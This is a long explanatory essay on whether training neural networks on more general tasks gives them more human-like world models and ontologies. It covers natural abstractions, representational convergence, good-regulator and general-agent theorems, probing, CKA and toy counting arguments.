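# Does training on more general tasks give AI systems a more human-like model of the world?

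## The hypothesis, its terms and how it can be measured

Most current artificial intelligence uses neural networks, programs that learn from examples. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs come close to the desired ones. The network also acquires a *representation* of its inputs, which is the pattern of internal activity that encodes each one. Researchers have not settled what determines which representation a network acquires. One proposal is that it depends largely on *task generality*, meaning how wide a range of questions about its inputs the network learns to handle, from one fixed set of labels up to open questions. Sorting pictures into a few categories requires representing very little of what they show, whereas answering any question about them seems to require something like a model of the scene. A network trained to answer such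 questions may therefore come to divide the world into roughly the same things that people do.

### One photograph and three tasks

Suppose the input is a photograph of a brown cow standing on a beach. The tide is out, a man in a red hat is walking a dog behind the cow, and a boat lies on its side near the water.

A cow classifier only has to output whether a picture contains a cow. It can use any feature that separated cow pictures from other pictures during training, such as the outline of the head, the texture of the hide or, if most of the training cows stood in fields, the grass. A classifier that relied on grass would probably fail to detect a cow on the beach. Grass would then be a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task was meant to test. The man, the boat and the number of cows don't affect the answer. The classifier may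 encode them anyway, because ordinary training does little to remove surplus information. Experiments are needed to determine how much of it real classifiers keep.

A system that answers questions about pictures can be asked an endless variety of them, such as whether there is a cow, which animal is nearer the camera, whether the man could touch the cow without moving his feet, what colour his hat is, or whether the boat could float where it lies. No small set of features covers all of these. But if the question arrives together with the picture, the system can work out only what that question needs and discard the rest. The system must then be able to extract many kinds of information overall, but it may encode little of the scene when answering any one question.

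A system that describes images can get by with less, because it can choose what to mention. "A cow stands on a beach" is a good caption, though it leaves out nearly everything above. *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering* (Zitnick, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) shows how little a caption may require. It describes an algorithm that collects the captions people wrote for similar-looking training images and returns the one most like the others. Human judges rated 21.6% of these borrowed captions as good as or better than captions people had written for the image itself, against 27.3% for the more elaborate systems of the time. The paper also reports how well people answered questions about pictures. They got 33% right using common sense alone, 57% with only a caption, and 78% with the picture itself. So an ordinary caption contains some of the information needed to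 answer open questions but omits a good deal. Writing a description detailed enough to let a stranger answer any question would require more, but hardly anyone writes those.

### Tasks and world models

A *narrow classifier* is a system trained only to assign inputs to a fixed list of categories. A network that can tell a thousand kinds of object apart is still narrow, because nobody can ask it a new question.

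*AI-complete* tasks are at the opposite extreme from it. Researchers think that fully solving one would require general intelligence. Fanya Montalvo coined the phrase by analogy with "NP-complete", a computer science term for the hardest problems in a certain large class. A fast method for any one of these problems would provide fast methods for all the others. Erik Mueller used "AI-complete" in a similar sense in his 1987 doctoral dissertation. The label is informal and fits some tasks less well than it once did. Machine translation, for example, was once considered AI-complete, but large language models (networks trained on vast amounts of text) now do it routinely.

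Describing pictures and answering questions were early candidates for tests of general understanding. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, is said to have told a student in 1966 to connect a camera to a computer and have it describe what it saw. Malinowski and Fritz (2014), in *Towards a Visual Turing Challenge*, proposed open questions about photographs of indoor scenes as a visual counterpart to Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. The questions in their dataset used 573 different nouns, counting only singular forms, while the best systems at the time for labelling regions of such photographs could distinguish at most 37 kinds of object. For text, Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, proposed toy tasks that test reading comprehension through questions, some of which require a system to chain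 several facts together.

Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, then built a dataset of about 760,000 free-form questions on some 250,000 images. They wanted an AI-complete task to require knowledge from more than one sub-field, such as vision and language together, and to have a clear numerical score. They thought captioning met neither condition, because a coarse impression of the scene and statistics about which words follow which were already enough to produce reasonable captions, and nobody knew how to grade captions automatically. The scoring condition applies only to the benchmark and doesn't restrict how a system that passes works internally. Malinowski and Fritz said explicitly that they wanted to judge only the answers and place no constraint on the internal representation.

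The hypothesis concerns what those tests do not measure. A *world model* is internal structure that encodes the state and regularities of whatever generates the data, and that the system uses to produce its outputs. An accurate map of the beach inside a network would not count as a world model if it had no effect on the network's outputs.

The post *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* has a compact way of writing down where a world model sits between seeing and answering. Let S be the set of states that a person thinks the world could be in, and let O(s) be what one would observe if the world were in state s. A person who observes ω first works out how probable each state is, given that observation, and then reads the answer to a question q off those probabilities:

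HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

If asked whether there is a cat in the room, the person might reply that there was one until recently and that it has probably just left, although no cat is visible in ω. The reply depends on S, in which cats continue to exist when out of sight and can leave through doors. Training a machine to reproduce the person's replies constrains its output for each pair of q and ω, but does not require it to use the same S.

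An *ontology* is the set of objects, properties and relations into which a system divides the world. The ordinary human ontology includes cows, hats and the relation "nearer than". A *natural ontology* is one that many different learners, including humans, would arrive at because of how the world is structured. People disagree about whether any ontology is natural in this sense. The term *human-like* means little without a specified measure, such as similarity judgements, patterns of error or brain activity, because a system can be close to people on one measure and far from them on another.

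### Three claims that come apart

People who find the hypothesis plausible often have one of three different claims in mind.

- **The information claim:** general tasks force a model to hold more information about the world.
- **The convergence claim:** general tasks make different models more like one another.
- **The human-likeness claim:** general tasks make models more like humans.

It is easy to slide from the top of this list to the bottom, and each slide needs an argument of its own.

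A model can hold all the information and still represent it in a way no other model does. John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), gives an example in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). A system could encrypt everything on the way in and decrypt everything on the way out, with what looks like noise in between, and its behaviour would still be optimal. Two such systems with different keys would give the same answers about the cow, the hat and the boat, but their internal activity would have nothing visible in common. Wentworth thinks real systems avoid this because training favours solutions that still work after small changes to the data or the network. This is an extra assumption about training, and it doesn't follow from the breadth of the task.

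Models can also resemble one another without resembling people. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs might both rely on grass. They would agree closely with each other, but both would misclassify beach photographs that a child would get right. Several very capable systems could also share a useful concept that no human has yet thought of, just as some ancient cultures had no concept of zero.

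If several models all came very close to humans on some measure, they would also be close to one another on it. Good evidence for the human-likeness claim is therefore some evidence for the convergence claim. But models could agree with one another without being close to humans, so finding that they agree is not enough to establish the human-likeness claim.

### Where the idea comes from

The hypothesis as worded here has no obvious author, but several people have defended similar ideas. In 2015 Kaj Sotala, who writes on AI safety, suggested that for a given task and kind of data there is a best way to organise the data, and that learners will tend to find it. If so, humans and machines might learn the same concepts even with quite different machinery. His main example was word embeddings, in which a network assigns each word a long list of numbers. A network that must judge whether sentences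 are valid has to accept "the king sat on his throne" and reject "the king sat on her throne", so encoding gender is useful. In trained embeddings, the change in numbers that leads from "man" to "woman" also leads, roughly, from "king" to "queen", although no programmer specified that relationship.

Sotala tied the best organisation to the task, so task generality matters because a different task might have a different best organisation. In a later comment on Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he quoted his old proposal and questioned it, saying that concepts now seemed to him quite task-specific. In his example, traditional Polynesian sailors navigate by imagining a third "reference" island and tracking its position against the stars. Western anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency harbour, though it may not exist, and the sailors had great trouble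 with maps drawn from above. Both groups had the same kind of brain and were on the same sea, but their tools and methods had given them different concepts.

Another view relates a model's strength to how easily people can understand it. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) gave his understanding of the view of Olah, a researcher known for work on reading the insides of neural networks. On this view, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are hard to understand because they can't express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. Still stronger models have crisper concepts, up to about human level, after which the concepts stay crisp but become alien. The evidence was that people found InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, easier to understand than the weaker AlexNet from 2012.

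Olah has asked people not to rely on this curve. In a comment under *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* he called it a vague intuition that he had drawn for a talk in about 2017, and he listed other possible explanations. The weaker models may have overfitted, meaning they memorised quirks of their training data. They may have packed more features into each unit, which made single units hard to interpret. The pattern may also be specific to vision. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, doubted that it holds for language, since tiny language models are easier to understand than large ones. Both of Olah's main examples were classifiers trained on the same collection of labelled photographs, so the task hardly differed between them. If concepts did get clearer from one to the other, a stronger model was enough to cause it, without a more general task. A difference between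 a small narrow model and a large general one may therefore not be due to the task.

Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the most developed of these ideas, and it holds that shared concepts come from the world. *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides it into three parts. First, for most systems, the information that matters far away from the system is much smaller than a full description of it. Second, these small summaries are the high-level concepts that humans typically use. Third, a wide variety of learners will arrive at approximately the same summaries. A water bottle, for example, contains an enormous number of particles, but six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe whether the lid is open. Almost everything else about the particles gets lost in noise before it can affect anything across the room. Under what Wentworth calls the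 telephone theorem, if things interact only with their neighbours, the only information that stays relevant over long distances is information that each step passes on almost perfectly. He told AXRP that the theorem is about the world and did not yet cover learners, so the third part of the hypothesis remained a conjecture.

Wentworth also argues from how children learn words. A baby can learn "apple" from one or two examples. By his rough count, a learner with no prior idea of which groupings are sensible would need something like two to the power of a million labelled images. Babies must therefore start from a short list of candidate concepts, and natural abstractions would explain where the list comes from. Another possible explanation is that evolution built in a list that suits humans, which would let babies learn just as fast.

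Wentworth's reply to his commenters connects these ideas to task generality. He wrote that natural abstractions are the information relevant to many different things in many different places. He also expects them to form a discrete menu, meaning that a mind may use the concept of a tree or lack it, but no second concept is arbitrarily close to it. A mind's goals affect only which concepts it uses from this menu, which is set by the world. If so, a cow classifier needs one or two of these concepts and could get by with a shortcut that is not on the menu at all. A system facing open questions would need a large part of the menu, and humans use a large part of it too. Commenters disputed that the concepts are discrete. One argued that concepts should shift continuously with small changes in a learner's values, senses and training, much as the best compression of an image does. Another accepted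 that useful summaries exist, but not the much stronger claim that each thing has only one good summary. The human-likeness claim needs something close to that stronger claim.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing and pessimistic writer on the dangers of AI, expects machine ontologies to be foreign to ours. Wentworth puts roughly 10 to 20% on Yudkowsky being basically right. The question matters to both of them because, if human concepts can't be translated faithfully into a powerful system's own terms, nobody can reliably tell that system what to do. Yudkowsky's reply under the post is milder than Wentworth's summary. He would not be surprised to find something recognisable as thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less of a match for concepts that involve actions and what can be done with things, and least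 for concepts that involve the thinker's own workings. His example is "easy to understand", because easiness is not in the environment and a machine may have nothing corresponding to human effort.

That grading is useful for the cow on the beach. Even Yudkowsky expects some agreement on questions like how many of its legs are in the water. Whether the scene is funny depends far more on the person looking, so a system could match people very well on the first kind of question, and that would be little evidence that it matches them on the second.

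### The human-data confound

Sotala raised the most serious objection to his own evidence. Word embeddings are learned from human sentences by predicting or judging such sentences, so they naturally sort the world as humans do. The network learns the human ontology from people's writing, and a machine learning directly from the world might not find the same one. He thought the criticism was fair, and took from the embeddings only the mild hope that a system trained on human feedback might pick up human concepts.

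The problem also affects image data. Agrawal and colleagues told their question writers to stump an imaginary smart robot with questions that any human could easily answer by looking, so the questions follow human concepts by design. Photographs also reflect human choices. Zitnick and colleagues noted that even randomly sampled web images resemble one another, because people tend to photograph the same things. A category label is human data too, but a very small amount, so in practice moving from labels to captions to open questions increases both task generality and the quantity of human language. A commenter on Wentworth's post saw this as an advantage for alignment, since training a system to predict English captions directly rewards it for representing pictures in terms of English concepts.

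A model that copies human concepts from its training data may be good enough for someone who only wants machines with human concepts, but it provides almost no evidence for a natural ontology. Researchers can distinguish copying from independently learning the same concepts by varying the breadth of the task while holding the human data fixed, or by using an artificial world that contains no human data.

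### Four measures

Four toy networks, each given the same four photographs, illustrate the measurements. Network A has one unit, which is positive for a cow and negative otherwise. Network B has one such unit for the beach. Network C has both units, and network D is the same as C except that its beach unit's output is ten times as large.

| Photograph | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on a beach | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 10 |
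| Cow in a field | 1 | −1 | 1, −1 | 1, −10 |
| Beach, no cow | −1 | 1 | −1, 1 | −1, 10 |
| Field, no cow | −1 | −1 | −1, −1 | −1, −10 |

A *linear probe* provides evidence about the information claim. The researcher records a network's activity for many inputs, fits a weighted sum of the units' activity to a known quantity, and checks the fit on inputs not used in the fitting. A probe for "cow" succeeds on A, C and D but does no better than guessing on B. With a real network and real photographs, the probe might predict the distance from the cow to the water.

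A successful probe shows that the quantity can be read from the network's activity. Testing whether the network uses it requires changing the activity along the direction the probe found and checking whether the outputs change to match. A failed probe does not show that the information is missing. In C, no weighted sum of the two units gives "a cow or a beach, but not both", though the network holds everything needed to work it out. The deeper limitation is that a person chooses what to probe for. Probes can find human concepts inside a network but will miss non-human ones, so even many successful probes are little evidence of how much else the network represents.

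*Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, bears on the convergence claim. It is a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. In its simplest version, write the activity of one network as a table X and of the other as a table Y, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and subtract each column's average. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The networks may have different numbers of units, and rotating one network's activity leaves the score unchanged, so it does not matter which unit does what.

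A and B score 0 because the presence of a cow is unrelated to the presence of a beach in these four pictures. A and C score 0.71. C and D also score 0.71, although they carry the same information. D scores almost 1 with B but only 0.01 with A, even though a probe can detect cows from D without error. CKA gives most weight to whatever varies most, so an important feature that varies little can have almost no effect on the score. A high score also doesn't show which features the two networks share, and the shared feature might be grass.

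The *odd-one-out task* is a common test of likeness to humans. People see three items, say a cow, a seagull and a deckchair, and pick the one least like the other two. Most would presumably pick the deckchair. To get a model's choice, researchers compute how similar its representations are for each of the three pairs, and take the item outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. A model that encoded mainly where things usually occur might pair the seagull with the deckchair and leave out the cow. The score is the share of triplets on which the model and people agree. Guessing gives a score of one in three, and even a perfect model would fall short of 100% because people also disagree with one another.

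A model's choice alone does not show the reason for it. A model could group the cow and the seagull because both are animals or because both are white in those pictures, and only carefully selected triplets would distinguish these reasons. The task also tests only similarity, not whether a model knows that the man could touch the cow or that the boat cannot float on sand.

The remaining measure is the *prediction of brain activity*. A person looks at several hundred pictures while a scanner records the response of each small block of brain tissue. The researcher feeds the same pictures to the network, fits a weighted sum of the network's units to the response of each block, and tests the prediction on new pictures. If a block's activity rises whenever the network's units for animals are active, the prediction for the cow on the beach will be accurate. Sotala had in mind a related test for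 comparing a machine's concepts with a person's, based on work by Shinkareva and colleagues (2011). They trained a program to recognise categories of tools and dwellings from the brain activity of people reading words, then applied it to the brain activity of someone whose data had not been used in training and who was looking at drawings. It worked reliably for 8 of 12 participants, which suggests that people share a fair amount of conceptual structure.

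The weak point of this method is the fitting. With thousands of units to combine, a weighted sum can often find something that tracks the brain, even if the network as a whole isn't organised like one. A network may therefore score higher simply because it has a richer set of features. Simple visual properties, such as brightness or the number of edges, can also produce good predictions in parts of the brain that respond to them, even if neither the network nor that part of the brain has any concept of a cow. Scanner data are also noisy, which limits how high any score can go and makes it hard to tell two fairly good models apart.

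## Theoretical arguments that more tasks force a world model

The best-known theoretical argument for the hypothesis is that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for few. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) treat each task and each training example as a constraint that rules out some of the representations that met all the earlier ones. They call this the *Multitask Scaling Hypothesis*, and they expect networks trained on more tasks to grow alike because fewer solutions are open to them. Cao and Yamins had earlier made much the same argument about difficulty, which they called the contravariance principle. Harder goals have fewer solutions, so two systems that both achieve a hard goal will probably resemble each other, even if one of them is a brain.

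### Eight states and eight codes

Suppose the beach scene can vary in only three ways. There is a cow or there isn't, the tide is in or out, and the man's hat is red or blue. The world then has eight possible states. A network takes the current state as input, stores one of eight internal codes, and later answers questions from the code alone. An *encoding* is a rule that assigns a code to every state, and it may assign the same code to several states. With eight choices of code for each of eight states, there are 8⁸ encodings, or 16,777,216.

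If a network only has to report whether there is a cow, an encoding works as long as no state with a cow shares a code with a state without one. Far fewer encodings work if the network must also report the tide, and fewer still if it must also report the hat.

| Questions to answer | Encodings that work | Share of all encodings | Ways of grouping the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16,777,216 | 100% | 4,140 |
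| Cow | 2,217,320 | 13.2% | 225 |
| Cow and tide | 351,120 | 2.1% | 16 |
| Cow, tide and hat | 40,320 | 0.24% | 1 |

The last column counts only the ways of grouping states together, ignoring which code each group gets. For the cow question, the four states that contain a cow can be grouped in 15 ways, and so can the four that don't, which makes 15 × 15 = 225 groupings. A network that has to answer all three questions has to give each state its own code, so only one grouping is left. The 40,320 encodings are the 8 × 7 × 6 × … × 1 ways of assigning eight codes to eight states.

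So the information claim holds in this small world. The 40,320 complete encodings make up 1.8% of the encodings that answer the cow question, 11.5% of those that answer two questions, and all of those that answer three.

The convergence claim is less well supported. The 40,320 survivors are all relabellings of one another, and two of them can use different codes for every state. Wentworth's encrypting system would be one of the survivors. The tasks determine what information the network keeps, but not how it organises that information.

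### What the count takes for granted

A new task reduces the number of possible encodings only if it requires something the earlier tasks did not. "Is there a cow?" and "Is there no cow?" together leave the same 2,217,320 encodings as either one alone. A longer list of tasks is guaranteed to leave no more solutions than a shorter list only if it includes the shorter one. Otherwise, a hundred near-duplicate tasks can constrain a network less than two very different ones. The constraint depends on how wide a range the tasks cover, so "task generality" is a better term than "number of tasks".

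The toy network also has to store its code for the scene before it receives the question. If it received both together, two codes, one for "yes" and one for "no", would be enough for any question. Many systems that answer questions about images receive the image and the question together, so the count applies only partly to them.

Another assumption is that training finds a solution. With only seven codes, no encoding answers all three questions, and different networks could make different errors. Huh and colleagues address this with what they call the capacity hypothesis, that bigger models are more likely to reach a shared optimum. But extra capacity also creates more solutions. With sixteen codes, 518,918,400 encodings answer all three questions, about 12% of all possible encodings. A large network has room for many more arrangements than it needs, and the tasks alone don't rule out a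 strange one.

Huh and colleagues therefore add a third hypothesis, that deep networks are biased towards simple solutions and that the bias is stronger in larger networks. Some of this bias comes from deliberate penalties on complexity during training, and some appears without them. It would help to explain why large networks converge on similar arrangements when many are possible. But it can also make networks trained on narrow tasks converge. A network that used as few codes as possible, and had to answer only the cow question, would always sort the eight states into "cow" and "no cow". Any two such networks would group the states identically, though neither would represent the tide or the hat. If the simplicity bias accounts for much of the similarity between networks, training on more general tasks may change which features they represent in common more than how closely their representations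 match.

The hypothesis does not extend to narrow systems. Huh and colleagues accept that a system for predicting protein structures and one for keeping a car in its lane may have little in common, and that a special-purpose system may do best with shortcuts or with a representation detached from reality. But they argue that some training objectives that look like one task amount to many. A network that predicts the next word in varied text has to handle arithmetic in one passage and geography in another. On this view, the number of objectives a programmer writes down is a poor guide to how general the training is. Park used an artificial world to test whether adding tasks makes networks more alike, but we can't work out from the number of tasks alone how real training selects among the solutions that fit them all.

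### Regulators and agents with many goals

An older line of work concerns what a system needs to know to control something. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published what became known as the good regulator theorem, usually summed up as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." A regulator is anything that responds to the state of a system to keep the outcome steady, as a thermostat does.

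*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Conant and Ashby's theorem proves much less than its reputation suggests. The theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to a given state in the same way. Conant and Ashby counted this fixed rule as a model, but the rule could give the same response to every state. For example, if the best policy for a greenhouse were to leave the heater on all year, a heater with no sensors would count as a model of the weather under their definition.

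Wentworth proposed a repair in 2021 that separates when the regulator observes the system from when it acts. The regulator first sees some data and stores a summary in memory. It then learns which of many possible games it is playing and chooses an action using the summary and the rules of that game. If every pair of different beliefs about the system calls for different actions in at least one game, a regulator that plays every game as well as possible can't store the same summary for any two beliefs. Its memory must therefore hold everything the data revealed about how probable each state is.

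The eight-state world has the same structure, with codes as the memory and questions as the games. One game requires two codes, and three sufficiently different games require all eight. In both cases, no single goal forces the memory to be rich. It has to be rich because the goal is still unknown when the regulator fills it.

Richens and colleagues reached a stronger conclusion without assuming anything about memory. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. Each action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen at some point and switching on the dishwasher in the next step, and a goal may offer a choice between several sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is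 the goal's depth, *n*. The agent can be imperfect, but on every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have, where δ is its failure rate.

They proved that anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch what it does can work out the environment's transition probabilities. If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another and *P̂* is the estimate, then

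|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with probability 0.3 and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.23 when the goals have 10 steps. This limit falls to 0.07 at 100 steps and 0.02 at 1,000.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. For example, a robot stands in front of a stiff door that opens on 30% of attempts, but the experimenter doesn't know that figure. The robot must press one of two buttons and then try the door 20 times. Pressing the left button wins the bet if the door opens at most *r* times, and pressing the right button wins if it opens more than *r* times. When *r* is small, a competent robot presses the right button. As the experimenter raises *r*, the robot switches to the left button at 6, because the door is now more likely than not to open six times or fewer. The experimenter divides 6 by 20 and gets 0.3, the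 probability that the door opens, without looking inside the robot. If the robot sometimes chooses badly, the switching point is less precise, which is why the bound includes the failure rate.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents whose goals all concern only the very next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed. Richens and colleagues constructed an agent that is optimal for all such goals and whose behaviour is compatible with any value of a given transition probability, so observing the agent reveals nothing useful about that probability. A cow classifier resembles this agent in that its task ends after one output. This is only an analogy, because the theorem concerns agents that act in an environment, and neither the classifier nor a system that answers questions about photographs does that.

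The length of the goals appears to matter more here than their number. The proof needs only *n* carefully chosen either-or goals, a tiny part of everything the agent could be asked to do. Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply to them, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

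The proof also requires a deterministic agent and a fully observable environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions. For agents that randomise, the result holds only if the failure rate is below one half, because an agent that chose between two bets by coin toss could succeed about half as often as the best agent while revealing nothing about the environment. For deterministic agents, the paper also shows that goals offering a choice between two sequences are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster as the goals get longer.

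His extension to hidden states has the odd consequence that an agent's behaviour must reveal the transition probabilities between states even if all the states look identical to it. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without finding out that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The terms used to state the tasks therefore partly determine what a competent system must know, and when people write the questions, they use human terms.

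Richens and colleagues claim only to have recovered a set of probabilities implied by the agent's behaviour, and their proof doesn't establish that the agent uses these probabilities for planning. Since the behaviour depends on the agent's internal activity, the information must be somewhere in that activity, but it could take any of a vast number of forms. It can also be patchy, because an imperfect agent may know almost nothing about rare transitions. The theorem gives good support to the claim that capable agents with long goals contain this information. But the experimenter supplies the list of states, so the theorem leaves open whether an agent divides the world into those states at all.

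### From information to format

How a code is read limits which encodings are usable. If the eight codes are the on-off patterns of three units, 40,320 encodings keep all the information, but only 48 of them give each feature its own unit. All 40,320 are equally good if whatever reads the code can consult a lookup table. But if it can only compare a weighted sum of the three units with a cut-off, as the last step of many real networks does, only 240 encodings allow correct answers to all three questions. Most encodings scatter the cow states among the codes so that no single cut-off on a weighted sum can separate them from the other states.

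A wider range of tasks can shape the format of an encoding, but only if the readout is too simple to undo an awkward arrangement. Suppose the network must also answer whether both features in each of the three pairs are present, such as a cow and a low tide. If the readout is a weighted sum with a cut-off, these questions reduce the 240 encodings to exactly the 48 that give each feature its own unit. They rule out no encodings if the readout is a lookup table, because the code already contains the information needed to answer them.

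Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, proved a result of this kind for features that vary continuously. They represent each situation as a hidden point with *D* coordinates. For a piece of fruit, these might be its ripeness and its calorie content. The network never sees the coordinates, only a series of noisy measurements of them, scrambled by a fixed function that may be complicated but never gives two different points the same result. Each task is to decide which side of a straight boundary through the hidden space the point lies on, and the network must give the correct probabilities for all the tasks at once.

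The network's internal state must contain the best available estimate of the hidden point if there are at least as many tasks as coordinates, the boundaries together cover every direction in the space, and the measurements contain some noise. A linear probe can approximately read off the coordinates if the function that turns internal activity into probabilities has the usual S shape. As the number of tasks grows far beyond *D*, with boundaries in random directions, the coordinates also come to lie at right angles to one another in the network's activity. The other coordinates then interfere little with reading any one of them, so a readout that learned to detect ripeness from bananas would have a good chance of working on mangoes.

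Noise helps because it makes the probability of a "yes" depend on the distance to the boundary. Suppose a point has two coordinates, and the tasks are to say whether each is positive. After several noisy measurements, each coordinate is known with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the correct probability that the first coordinate is positive is 84%, its estimate must be one standard deviation above zero, at about 0.1. If the probability for the second is 16%, its estimate must be about −0.1. Together, the two probabilities give the point's estimated position. Without noise, the answers would be just "yes" and "no", which would only narrow the point down to a quarter of the space.

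The guarantee holds for perfect classifiers, though the expected error of an imperfect one falls as the number of tasks rises, provided its mistakes on different tasks are independent. Vafidis and colleagues also found the predicted representations in networks they trained, including small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. In an earlier paper, *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021), networks that shared their internal layers across several tasks on synthetic data seemed to separate the underlying factors better than networks with a single task.

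A network can separate factors without finding the ones that people use. If boundaries run in all directions, nothing favours ripeness and calories over, say, their sum and their difference, which are also at right angles and which a probe could read just as well. Something has to favour particular directions. Vafidis and colleagues mention a proof by Lachapelle and others that uses sparse tasks and a training penalty that keeps the readouts sparse. If most questions about fruit concern either ripeness or calories, and the readouts must draw on as few parts of the representation as possible, it helps to represent each factor separately, so the network learns the factors that the questions are about.

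Huh and colleagues obtain a format from a different simple readout. They consider networks that learn to judge whether two observations occurred close together in time. The network represents each observation as a list of numbers, and it makes its judgement by multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In an idealised world, training at its best makes this similarity score equal, apart from a constant, to

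log( P(*a* given *b* nearby) / P(*a*) )

which compares how often *a* turns up near *b* with how often it turns up in general. If cows appear near grass four times as often as chance would predict, the score is the logarithm of 4, whether the network learned from pictures or from text. Networks with different senses would then arrange the world in the same way. But the proof requires each observation to preserve everything about the event behind it, and ordinary captions and photographs don't. As Huh and colleagues concede, it is hard to see how an image could convey a belief in freedom of speech. The agreement in this proof also comes from a single objective and the shape of its readout, without any increase in the number of tasks.

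These arguments constrain a network's activity only at the point where it produces its answers. Earlier layers could still differ between networks, because later layers can rearrange their output. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, tried to extend the constraint to earlier layers. They distinguish a weak match, in which one network's activity is a weighted sum of the other's, from a strong match, in which individual units pair up one to one, differing only in scale. Between layers, networks apply a nonlinear step, for example by setting all negative values to zero. If the units of two networks don't line up before this step, it changes their activity in different ways, and weighted sums can no longer convert one network's activity into the other's. Two networks that match weakly both before and after the step must therefore match strongly before it, at least for the units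 whose nonlinearity the task needs. If a layer has 100 units and the task needs the nonlinearity of 80 of them, at least 80 must pair up.

Yamins and Nayebi then proved that in networks without redundant units, a match at the final layer almost always implies a match at the layers before it. Exceptions exist but are vanishingly rare among all possible settings of the network. They conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. They leave open whether real networks and brains are minimal, and whether training steers networks towards the rare exceptions. Minimality is a strong assumption for modern networks, which usually have far more units than their tasks need.

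Their measure of difficulty counts the nonlinear units that a task forces a layer to use. This does not measure generality, because a single demanding task can require many units. One of the patterns they set out to explain comes from narrow classifiers. The theorem may well explain why such networks resemble one another, but it gives no reason to think that training on open questions would make them more alike, unless open questions are also harder in this sense.

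### From a shared optimum to human concepts

A single format shared by all capable networks might still not be the human one. Comments on Kaj Sotala's post *Concept Safety* (2015) address this possibility. Sotala had suggested that each task and kind of data has a best organisation, and Jacob Cannell thought this was too cautious. He argued that for any given goal, data and limits on computation, there can be only one optimal solution, apart from equivalent encodings of it. Learners can't be expected to find the exact optimum of a realistic problem, but he thought the range of solutions shrinks towards a point as they approach it.

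The eight-state world is a problem for this argument. When the cow question is the only task, 225 groupings allow perfect answers, and none is better than the others unless the goal includes something else, such as a penalty for using extra codes. Cannell also sets aside equivalent encodings, which in this world are the 40,320 relabellings, so his single optimum does not determine the format.

Sotala replied that a shared optimum would lead to human concepts only if the same organisation were optimal for both living cells and digital computers, and if the human brain had evolved something close to it. He thought the first condition was probably false if taken literally, although designers might get around this by not fully optimising a machine for digital hardware. He thought the second depended on the subject. People combine what they see with what they hear or feel in nearly the way that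 Bayesian statistics prescribes, but he expected the brain to use far from ideal representations for abstract mathematics, which is recent in evolutionary terms.

Cannell answered with an example from vision. Cells in the first visual area of the brain respond to short stripes and edges at particular angles, and artificial networks that learn from natural images usually develop very similar detectors in their first layer. He also argued that the cortex starts with random connections and learns everything with the same general method, so it wouldn't need a special evolved representation for mathematics. Sotala accepted that the evidence for a general method was good, but he still expected evolution to have tuned it to the problems that mattered to our ancestors. His example was people's specialised ability to reason about other people.

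The edge detectors are good evidence that brains and machines can arrive at the same solution. But edges are the simplest structure in an image, and narrow classifiers develop edge detectors too, so they don't show that general tasks make machines more human-like. Brains and machines could also agree about edges and still disagree about what counts as a cow. Another commenter asked whether anyone knows what goals and constraints shaped human learning. Cannell's argument implies the same optimum only for learners that share all of these, and a machine trained on photographs and text shares few of them.

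Sotala later came to see concepts as tools, like the reference islands of the Polynesian navigators, so a learner divides up the world in whatever way serves its goals. Some psychologists think that a concept combines the look and sound of a thing with the feelings it usually causes and the movements for dealing with it. A person's concept of a dog might then include throwing it a ball. A system that answers enough questions about dogs will learn that people throw balls for them without ever having to throw one. Training on more tasks should favour concepts that serve many goals at once, which is roughly what Wentworth hopes for. But human concepts serve a particular mix of goals, and the counting argument gives no reason to expect that mix in particular. Developers may supply it themselves, since many of them set out to build systems that reason like people, as Huh and colleagues note.

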